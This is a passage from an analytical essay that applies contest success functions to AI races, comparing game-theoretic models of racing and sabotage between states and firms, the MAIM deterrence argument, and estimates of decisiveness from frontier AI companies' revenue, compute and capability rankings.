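Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use Hirshleifer's logistic form. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If they make the same choice, the state with a capability lead of Δ wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/u}}$$

where u is technological uncertainty. (They write it as σ.) Decisiveness, k in the earlier notation, is 1/u. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Pausing while the rival races costs 0.15 of the lead. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C.

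For two level states with W = 1, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Uncertainty u | Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C is at least | Pausing is the best reply to racing if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

If C is below the figure in the middle column, both states race. If it is above the figure in the last column, both pause. In between, each state does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. When one state leads, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

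Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty encourages racing. This holds for level states and laggards, but a state with a long lead can be more willing to race when luck matters more, because a rival is then more likely to overtake it if it pauses. At a lead of 0.3, a leader facing a racing rival would pause at any C when u = 0.1, but only if C is at least 0.16 when u = 0.2.

Their explanation of u also fits the formula poorly. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always sum to one. In the formula, u only measures how much luck affects who reaches superintelligence first.

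The difference form also affects the size of the thresholds. Under this form, a fixed penalty of 0.15 for pausing has the same effect on the odds whether both states have a capability of 1 or 10. Under the ratio form, the effect on the logarithm of the odds would be about eleven times as large at a capability of 1 as at 10, so equally capable states would have less reason to race as their capabilities grew.

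### Races without a winner

Some models have no final winner, only profits that depend on who is ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance their technology at a fixed speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the more advanced firm moves forward.

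Their main results hold for many profit functions. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the leading technology gets at least as far as the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, but no further than the point where two tied firms would both want to stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

In their main example, a firm with technology b_i gets a logistic share of a prize that grows with its own technology:

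$$\pi_i = A\,e^{\beta b_i}\cdot\frac{e^{k b_i}}{e^{k b_i}+e^{k b_j}}$$

One more unit of technology raises a level firm's profit at a proportional rate of β + k/2, and the firm stops when the risk of disaster reaches that rate. With β = 0.3 and a disaster rate that starts at 0.2 and grows by 40 percent (continuously compounded) per unit of technology, the limits are:

| Decisiveness k | Floor | Ceiling |
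|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 6.11 |

A more decisive contest raises the ceiling because level firms have more to gain from pulling ahead. The floor eventually falls, since a firm whose rival is stuck at the start already has almost the whole market.

Whether there is a ceiling can depend on the success function. Suppose the disaster rate stays at 0.5 and β at 0.3. Under the logistic form with k = 1, equally advanced firms gain at a rate of 0.8 whatever their level of technology, so there is no ceiling. Under the ratio form with r = 1, they gain at a rate of 0.3 + 1/(2b), which falls as technology advances and equals the disaster rate at the ceiling, b = 2.5.

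The same two economists model firms that can slow down and speed up again in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Safety research advances at a fixed speed v, where 1 is the firms' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm is ahead of it. Profit is

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha b_i - \delta b_j} = e^{(\alpha-\delta)b_i}\cdot e^{\delta(b_i-b_j)}$$

where α is the gain from a firm's own capability and δ, which is smaller, is the harm from its rival's. The last factor equals the odds of winning in a logistic contest with k = δ. A share of a market cannot exceed one, but odds have no upper limit, so a leader always gains at the same proportional rate from moving further ahead. The model therefore has no closeness effect.

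Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate. They study equilibria that depend only on current capabilities and safety. They find that firms cannot sustain a safe pace in these equilibria if the rate is below (1 − v)(α − δ), and that racing is no longer an equilibrium if the rate is above (1 − v)α. Between these cutoffs, both a safe pace and racing are possible. With α = 2, δ = 1 and v = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

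More rivalry can make pacing easier or racing harder to escape, depending on whether α or α − δ stays fixed. If α stays at 2 and δ rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 because firms that race together gain less. If α − δ stays at 1 and δ rises from 1 to 2, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 but the upper one rises to 1.5, so racing remains an equilibrium at higher levels of risk.

These cutoffs come from the exponential profit function, but a related result is more general. When the risk of disaster is not too high, firms can keep pacing forever by threatening to race if either speeds up. This works if and only if both always prefer pacing together to racing together.

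Fudenberg and Koh also describe two earlier models. Stafford and colleagues (2022) studied a race to implement a risky technology in which competitors can learn more by waiting, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

### Adding sabotage to the models

The models imply different returns to sabotage even when two competitors are equally capable. The table compares the gain from reducing a rival's capability by a small amount with the gain from raising one's own by the same amount. It leaves out the risk of disaster, and none of its figures appear in the original papers.

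| Model | Gain from sabotage relative to own progress | Effect of greater decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | None |
| *Racing to Ruin*, logistic shares, k = 1 | 0.63 | Rises (0.77 at k = 2) |
| *Racing to Ruin*, firms compete on quantity | 0.5 | No such parameter |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, α = 2, δ = 1 | 0.5 | Rises with δ if α is fixed |

In Roussel's model the prize is fixed, so sabotage and progress are worth the same. With logistic shares in *Racing to Ruin*, progress also increases the prize, but sabotage does not. A more decisive contest makes a firm's share matter more relative to the size of the prize, which shifts incentives towards sabotage. When firms compete on quantity, better technology lowers a firm's costs, and cutting its own unit cost adds twice as much to its profit margin as raising its rival's by the same amount.

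Roussel's model is the simplest one to extend. Leave out the risk of disaster, so that a state's expected payoff is 1 − W + PW, and let a unit of sabotage take one unit off the rival's capability. The value of a small amount of sabotage, per unit, is then

$$W\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial \Delta} = \frac{W\,P(1-P)}{u}$$

| Uncertainty u | Level | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 | Erasing a whole lead of 1 |
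|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50W | 0.39W | 0.21W | 0.38W |
| 0.25 | 1.00W | 0.42W | 0.07W | 0.48W |

Halving uncertainty doubles the value of a unit of sabotage when two states are level, from 0.5W to 1.0W. When one state leads by 1, the same change cuts that value from 0.21W to 0.07W for both.

The last column gives the total value to a laggard of erasing a lead of 1, which rises as uncertainty falls. If sabotage costs 0.3W per unit and u = 0.25, the laggard loses on the first unit but nets 0.18W by erasing the entire lead. A first-order condition would therefore imply that a distant laggard does not sabotage its rival, even though a large enough attack would be profitable.

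The exact numbers depend on the logistic curve. With a straight-line success function that has the same slope at a tie, sabotage at u = 0.25 would be worth 1.0W per unit up to a lead of 0.5 and nothing beyond it.

Disaster risk can raise the value of sabotage. Suppose one state pauses while the other races, with W = 1 and C = 5. If the paused state wins, it gets 1. If the racing state wins, the paused state expects −0.75. The difference between winning and losing is 1.75, rather than the 1 it would be without disaster risk. With W = 0, a safe loss is as good as a win, but the difference is still 0.9, so a state that doesn't care about being first could still want to sabotage a reckless rival.

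### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that sabotage already shapes competition between states. They expect states to disable a threatening AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage, because a rival that controlled a vastly more powerful AI would have other states at its mercy, and a rival that lost control of one would also endanger them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

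States could start with espionage and move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or a model's weights. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Covert sabotage is hard to spot because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Defence is difficult because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building underground could take three to five times as long.

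They do not give a success function, but their argument implies a very decisive one, because a large enough lead wins what they call a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over other states. Sabotage disables a whole project, so it resembles the knockout blows discussed earlier more than a small reduction in a rival's output.

The timing also differs, because a state has to make its threat before its rival decides whether to bid for dominance, whereas competitors in most of the models above choose effort and sabotage at the same time. An example with invented numbers shows why decisiveness matters. Two states each have 50, and the first can pay 20 to bid for the combined 100. It would win with probability 0.9, and otherwise the second state would win. If the second state does nothing, it expects 10. If it disables the project, it keeps its 50, less the cost of the attack and any retaliation.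 Its threat to do so is credible as long as that cost is below 40.

The bidder already has 50. It expects 70 from bidding if nobody attacks and 30 if an attack is certain to succeed, so it stays out if the attack would succeed at least half the time. If the bid had only a 0.6 probability of winning, the rival could expect 40 by doing nothing, so its threat to attack would be credible only if the attack cost less than 10. But the bid would then be worth only 40 to the bidder, which would stay out even without the threat.

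Deterrence also needs practical conditions that the example assumes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists clear red lines that rivals can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do so. Security at AI projects must also be strong enough to stop theft by non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and intervene. This range is narrow, and it is unclear who would keep security within it.

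### How large a lead has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. If AI improves in steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 without any single step being decisive. Such a lead may also be hard to keep. Catching up can take fewer resources than pushing ahead, since a laggard can train its systems on a leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think major AI companies cannot currently stop state-backed thieves from stealing models, which would close the gap but is not sabotage.

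Their payoff tables show what this does to the incentive to race. When the prize is complete dominance, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, so each state prefers to race whatever the other does. Once dominance becomes doubtful, racing alone is worth only 3, and racing is no longer better against a rival that holds back. (The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.)

This implies a success function in which a state dominates only if it is far enough ahead. Let L be the lead it needs:

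$$\Pr(i \text{ dominates}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_i-b_j-L)/u}}$$

When L = 1 and the states are level, each has a 12 percent chance of dominating at u = 0.5 and a 2 percent chance at u = 0.25, so most of the time nobody wins. Small amounts of sabotage lower the rival's chance by 21 percentage points per unit at u = 0.5 and by 7 at u = 0.25. Halving uncertainty therefore weakens the incentive for level states to sabotage each other, whereas it strengthens the incentive in Roussel's model.

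A state's chance of dominating is most sensitive to sabotage when its lead is close to L. At a lead of 1, sabotage lowers that chance at a rate of 100 percentage points per unit when u = 0.25 and 50 when u = 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states will attack to prevent a large disadvantage. This model fits that claim better than the ordinary logistic model, in which a small amount of sabotage is worth most at a tie. The disagreement may therefore be mainly about how big L is and whether anyone can get that far ahead.

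Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that sabotage would be a lasting deterrent. Better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites would gradually make large data centres less necessary, so an attack on one of them would do less damage. This would lower θ, the effectiveness of sabotage in the contest notation. If AI projects also became good at resisting cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and a state might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a race could lead to nuclear escalation too and a delay would give more time for safety work.

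*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that at most one party could win such a race, which leaves open the possibility that nobody wins. It also reports that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. That would make the prize smaller and so lower the returns to both racing and sabotage. But as the paper points out, states that wrongly fear a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis, so what governments believe about V and L could matter more than the true values.

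## What the record of frontier AI competition says about form and decisiveness

Companies that build the most advanced AI models compete for at least three prizes, each with its own rule for turning effort into winnings. Customers can buy from several developers at once, so rivals share the market's revenue. Only one developer can top a capability ranking at a time. The third prize is a lasting strategic advantage for one state or firm. Nobody has won it, so there are only arguments about how that contest would work.

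### Revenue and users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earned more than Anthropic, which makes Claude, until 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the two companies' combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic accounted for $9 billion of that, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. By late August 2026 the combined figure was $105 billion, with OpenAI at a little over $40 billion and Anthropic at a reported $65 billion.

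Quarterly revenue shows the same reversal. Anthropic's figures come from its own statements, including the prospectus it filed in October 2026, which Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's come from press reports. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) takes its OpenAI figures from the news site The Information, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the third-quarter figure to one unnamed person.

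| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, $ billion (press reports) | Anthropic, $ billion (company) | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 4.7 | 45% |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.6 | 63% |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 63% |

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 11 November 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a run rate of $81 billion. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026, carrying a Wall Street Journal story) puts OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The $50 billion figure comes from unnamed people.

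Some customers switch much faster than these totals suggest. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary and weak source, describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on the two companies' models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January 2026 to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. In odds, it rose from 0.25 to about 1.5, then fell to about 0.5. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and its users can probably switch more easily than most.

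The winner also depends on the measure. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told an interviewer that the volume of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) is a better measure than revenue. He said OpenAI charges less per token and is gaining share by volume. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but his point is fair, because a company that cuts prices to win users can lead in usage while trailing in revenue.

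### Estimating r from shares and inputs

Under the ratio form, and without sabotage, the odds between two competitors are (x_i/x_j)^r. Taking logarithms isolates r:

$$r = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(x_i/x_j)}$$

Here p is a competitor's share of the prize and x is its input. If a firm uses twice as much input as its rival and earns four times the revenue, the implied r is 2.

Comparable figures for both companies exist for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to 1,743,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in December 2025, and Anthropic 1,190,000. With run rates of $21 billion and $9 billion,

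$$r = \frac{\ln(21/9)}{\ln(1{,}743/1{,}190)} = \frac{0.847}{0.382} \approx 2.2$$

This estimate is fragile because the denominator is small. Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic. The ends of those ranges that put OpenAI furthest ahead give r = 0.9. At the opposite ends, Anthropic has more capacity than OpenAI and r is negative. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind, which rules out the negative values, but a capacity ratio of 1.2 would still give r = 4.6.

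Estimating r from spending gives a different result from estimating it from chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. OpenAI therefore spent about 2.3 times as much as Anthropic, which puts r at about 1. The two spending figures may not cover the same costs, so this estimate serves only as a check on the one from chips.

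### What would bias the estimate

Part of a company's computing capacity follows from its sales, because a company with more customers has to rent more chips to serve them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts research, training and inference (running finished models for users) together, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. If all compute served customers, and each dollar of revenue needed the same amount of compute, the formula would give r = 1 whatever the true decisiveness.

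Accounting matters nearly as much as the gap in compute. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's results, notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Later reports put it at about $50 billion, and Freedom Bunker attributes the difference to partners' gross revenue. The logarithm of 70/50 is 0.34, almost as large as the 0.38 in the denominator above. If OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 would also have been 40 percent higher on a gross basis, r would be 3.1.

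The formula omits inputs other than compute. OpenAI's head start with consumers raised both its revenue and its ability to pay for chips, so the formula attributes some of the head start's effect to compute and overestimates r. Undetected damage would also bias the estimate, because shares depend on effective effort while the chip count measures productive effort. If OpenAI had lost a tenth of the value of its compute to setbacks that nobody outside noticed, the true r would be 3.1, but the formula would still give 2.2.

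The events of 2026 are the hardest to fit to the formula. By the third quarter Anthropic was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI's estimates by developer stop at December 2025, so the same calculation can't be done for 2026. But OpenAI committed $50 billion for the year, far more than the almost $9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half. If OpenAI still had more compute, the formula would give a negative r, which would mean that more compute lowers a firm's share. The sensible reading is that compute is only one part of effective effort, and that paying customers' opinion of the latest model can outweigh it for several quarters.

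Total spending isn't enough to determine decisiveness either. Under the ratio form, two equal rivals each spend rV/4, so we can infer only the product of decisiveness, r, and the prize, V. OpenAI has signed computing commitments of around $750 billion to the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times, and the contracts that Anthropic names in its prospectus total roughly $637 billion, by Kahawatungu's count. If we round both to $700 billion, the figures are consistent with r = 1 and a prize of $2.8 trillion, or with r = 2 and a prize of $1.4 trillion.

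### What battles and sport offer

Researchers who estimate success functions from battles or sport have an advantage here, which is that they can observe many contests. The usual method is a regression. For each battle or match one records who won and what each side put in, such as troops or payroll, and fits one of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + r\,\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + k\,(x_i - x_j)$$

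where a captures any advantage that doesn't come from the input, such as playing at home. The slope is the decisiveness, and the equation that fits better indicates the form. If luck is normally distributed, the normal curve replaces the log odds on the left.

Comparing contests at different scales best distinguishes the two forms. Suppose a side with 200 units against its rival's 100 wins three-quarters of the time. The ratio form then implies r = ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.58, and predicts that a side with 400 against 200 also wins three-quarters of the time. The logistic difference form predicts that it wins nine times out of ten.

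Even with plenty of data, the sample is rarely random. An outnumbered general avoids battle unless he has another advantage, such as good ground, so the outnumbered armies that do fight win more often than their numbers would suggest. This makes numbers look less decisive than they are. Sports data have less of this bias because a league makes every team play every other. Dupuy's Second World War curves have a related problem, because the two armies differed in quality.

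The evidence on AI covers one market and two large sellers with comparable figures, over a period of less than a year in which their order changed. It is therefore closer to a single long match than to a season of separate matches.

### The top of the rankings

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

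Those counts are by model, and a company can replace its own leading model. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, seven models held the top place between August 2025 and early June 2026. Six were OpenAI's, and the other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for just over three weeks. The lead therefore passed to a new model six times but to a different company only twice. Counting by model makes the contest look more random than it is for the companies that might sabotage each other.

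Small leads are also hard to measure. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. A later version of Epoch AI's table reverses the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3. If that is a 90 percent range, each score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the difference between two independent scores has one of about 5.1. A true lead of 5 points would then show up as a lead about five times out of six, and a true lead of 0.3 points only slightly more than half the time. These estimates somewhat overstate the noise, because models take many of the same tests.

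Does compute buy a high score? The table sets the estimates for December 2025 beside each developer's best score by mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | Best index score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 161.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 148.9 |

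Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic but scored six points lower. A straight line through the five points gives about 7 index points per doubling of compute, but less than 4 without SpaceXAI. Five observations with this much scatter support little beyond the claim that compute helps.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by about seven months. The best one in the table, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June 2026, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. Dividing the 8.6-point gap to the top score by the frontier's gain of about 15 points a year gives the same lag.

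Catching up also seems to take less compute than leading. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

### Ratings and the difference form

Chess federations rate players with a system named after Arpad Elo, and several public leaderboards rate chatbots in a similar way, from the votes of users who compare two answers. If player i has rating R_i, the system assumes that

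$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

This is the logistic difference form with k = ln 10/400, or about 0.0058 per point. A lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,100 or 2,800 and 2,700. Now define strength as γ = 10^{R/400}. The same formula becomes

$$p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

which is the ratio form with r = 1. An Elo contest is thus a difference contest in ratings and a ratio contest in strength, and every 400 points multiply strength by ten.

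The 400 in the rating formula is a convention, so ratings alone cannot show how decisive a contest is. We also need to know how much inputs raise ratings. If doubling an input adds D rating points, the contest's decisiveness in that input is r = D/120. For example, r is 0.5 if doubling the input adds 60 points and 2 if it adds 240.

Like Elo ratings, the Epoch index requires a difference-form success function, because only differences between its scores are meaningful. The scale is set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Zero is therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to say that a model scoring 161 is 3 percent better than one scoring 156.

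### What a four-month delay does

Suppose a setback delays a developer by four months and otherwise changes nothing. How much has the developer lost? If a measure M doubles every T months, then a delay of δ months multiplies it by

$$2^{-\delta/T}$$

If a measure doubles every four months (T = 4), a four-month delay halves its value at any later date. On an index that gains 15 points a year, the same delay subtracts 5 points. The same delay therefore does multiplicative damage on the first measure and additive damage on the second.

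Recent growth rates give the following losses.

| Yardstick | Recent growth | Effect of a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, January to August 2026 | Doubled about every 4.4 months | 47% lower |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | About fourfold a year | 37% lower |
| Epoch index | About 15 points a year | 5 points lower |

The first two rows assume that the whole growth curve shifts by four months. This is a strong assumption for revenue, because customers who leave during a delay may not come back.

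The two descriptions also predict the same result. Suppose one measure doubles every four months and the index gains 5 points in the same period. A logistic contest on the index with k = 0.1 is then equivalent to a ratio contest on the measure with r = 5k/ln 2, or 0.72. Losing 5 points on the index multiplies the odds of winning by e^{−0.5}, or 0.61, and halving the measure multiplies them by 0.5^{0.72}, also 0.61.

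No model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of the rankings for four months, so a four-month delay to any later leader's release would have kept it from ever ranking first.

### Lost capacity and lost staff time

A developer can lose a fixed amount of computing capacity or a proportion of it. If a site stops working, its owner loses a fixed number of chips. This additive damage hurts small developers more. A loss of 200,000 H100 equivalents would have taken 11 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and 33 percent of SpaceXAI's. A fault that slows every chip by a tenth, or a shortage that cuts all deliveries in proportion, takes more capacity from the larger developer but the same share from each.

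The cost of replacing a fixed loss of compute depends on the rental market. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. If spare capacity is easy to find, the victim can replace what it lost at roughly the going price, and this constant repair cost keeps sabotage from rising with the prize. When chips are scarce, each replacement costs more than the last, and sabotage grows with the stakes. Rivals can also share a supplier. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so damage to that capacity would hurt several competitors at once, possibly including a customer that had hoped to gain from it.

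A developer that loses compute can also choose what to cut. It can serve fewer customers to protect its research, which reduces revenue now, or keep serving them and do less research, which lowers capability later. On the rough line through the five developers above, losing half of one's compute is associated with a drop of 4 to 7 index points, or about three to five months of progress.

Staff time works differently because it combines with compute. Suppose effective effort is the square root of compute times staff time:

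$$b = \sqrt{x\,h}$$

where h is staff time. A developer with 100 of each has b = 100. If an incident takes up 20 units of staff time, b falls by 10.6. A developer with 400 of compute and 100 of staff time has b = 200, and the same incident costs it 21.1. The loss of time is fixed, but the loss of effective effort is 10.6 percent in both cases, because idle researchers leave their chips less productive. Fixed losses of staff time therefore behave like multiplicative sabotage in any model where people and machines need each other. If the victim can instead hire replacements at higher pay, the damage belongs with the models in which sabotage raises a rival's costs. These are assumptions about how research works, and different ones would give a different mapping.

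### Markets: a moderately decisive ratio

Revenue fits a ratio form with a decisiveness of around 1 to 2, though the evidence is weak. Several developers earn large revenues at once, which would not last in a near all-pay contest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* and Fudenberg and Koh also assume that no single firm can take over the whole market.

The market could be more decisive if winnings pay for the next round. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. If each firm's next input were proportional to its present revenue, each round would raise the odds to the power r. At r = 1.5, OpenAI's odds of 2.3 at the end of 2025 would have become 3.6 and then 6.7. Instead, they fell to about 0.6 within eight months. One reason is that Anthropic, which has raised $141 billion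 in six years according to Mint, did not have to pay for compute out of its smaller revenue. Investors may be less generous to laggards once both companies depend on public markets, and the loop would then matter more.

Some people expect the market to concentrate. Dan Niles, an investment manager quoted by Asianet Newsable, talks about picking the one company that "survives the commoditization of this layer" and picks Anthropic.

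You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Their August figures give Anthropic about 32.5 percent of that and OpenAI about 20 percent. At r = 1, a 1 percent cut in OpenAI's effective effort would cost it about $320 million a year in revenue, of which about $130 million would go to Anthropic and the rest to other firms. A 1 percent improvement in Anthropic's own effective effort would bring it about $440 million, more than three times as much. All three figures rise in proportion to r. In the current market, a seller therefore has much more reason to improve its own models than to damage a competitor's, unless damage costs far less. The dollar gain from damage still grows with the market.

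### Rankings: a noisy difference

Competition for first place on a ranking looks like a difference-form contest with a lot of noise. Everyone who publishes an Elo-type rating assumes the difference form, though hardly anyone argues for this view explicitly. In a two-way contest of this kind, setting a rival back by one point is worth as much as gaining one. By mid-June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the index and the next developer was six points back, so if either had lost some of its chance of finishing first, almost all of it would have gone to the other.

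However, the prize is small, because a typical lead lasts about seven weeks and a saboteur would have to repeat the damage every few weeks to stay in front. First place matters mainly when it changes what customers buy. The jump in OpenAI's share after GPT-6 suggests it sometimes does, though that jump had partly reversed by early December.

### A single threshold: close to an all-pay auction

If the first developer past some threshold gains a lasting advantage, the contest is close to an all-pay auction. Hendrycks and colleagues hold this view about states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a commercial version in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Losing a market is less serious than being at another state's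 mercy, but in both versions the outcome depends on who reaches the threshold.

Roussel and colleagues leave open how decisive winning would be, letting the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything. The record so far supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that small leads are decisive, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after trailing far behind, and open-weight models follow the frontier within months. But no one had crossed the supposed threshold when this happened, and people who believe in a threshold expect it to change how rivals catch up.

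The returns to sabotage are unusual here because sabotage helps a rival only if it delays the leader by more than the lead. Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead and a rival can delay it. The table shows the rival's chance of arriving first, both when the arrival dates are certain and when the gap between them has a normally distributed error of 10 weeks.

| Delay to the leader | Dates certain | Error of 10 weeks |
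|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24% |
| 6 weeks | 0% | 46% |
| 8 weeks | 100% | 54% |
| 17 weeks | 100% | 84% |

If the dates are known for certain, delaying a rival by six weeks gains nothing, while delaying it by eight weeks wins the whole prize. Uncertainty about the dates makes even a short delay worth something.

Rivals may also misjudge the size of the lead. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a fixed lag, and find that a longer lag makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Public rankings also miss internal capabilities, since they score only the models that companies let others test. A state or firm that plans its response from the rankings could therefore think it is seven weeks behind when it is twenty, and delaying the leader by eight weeks would then gain it very little.
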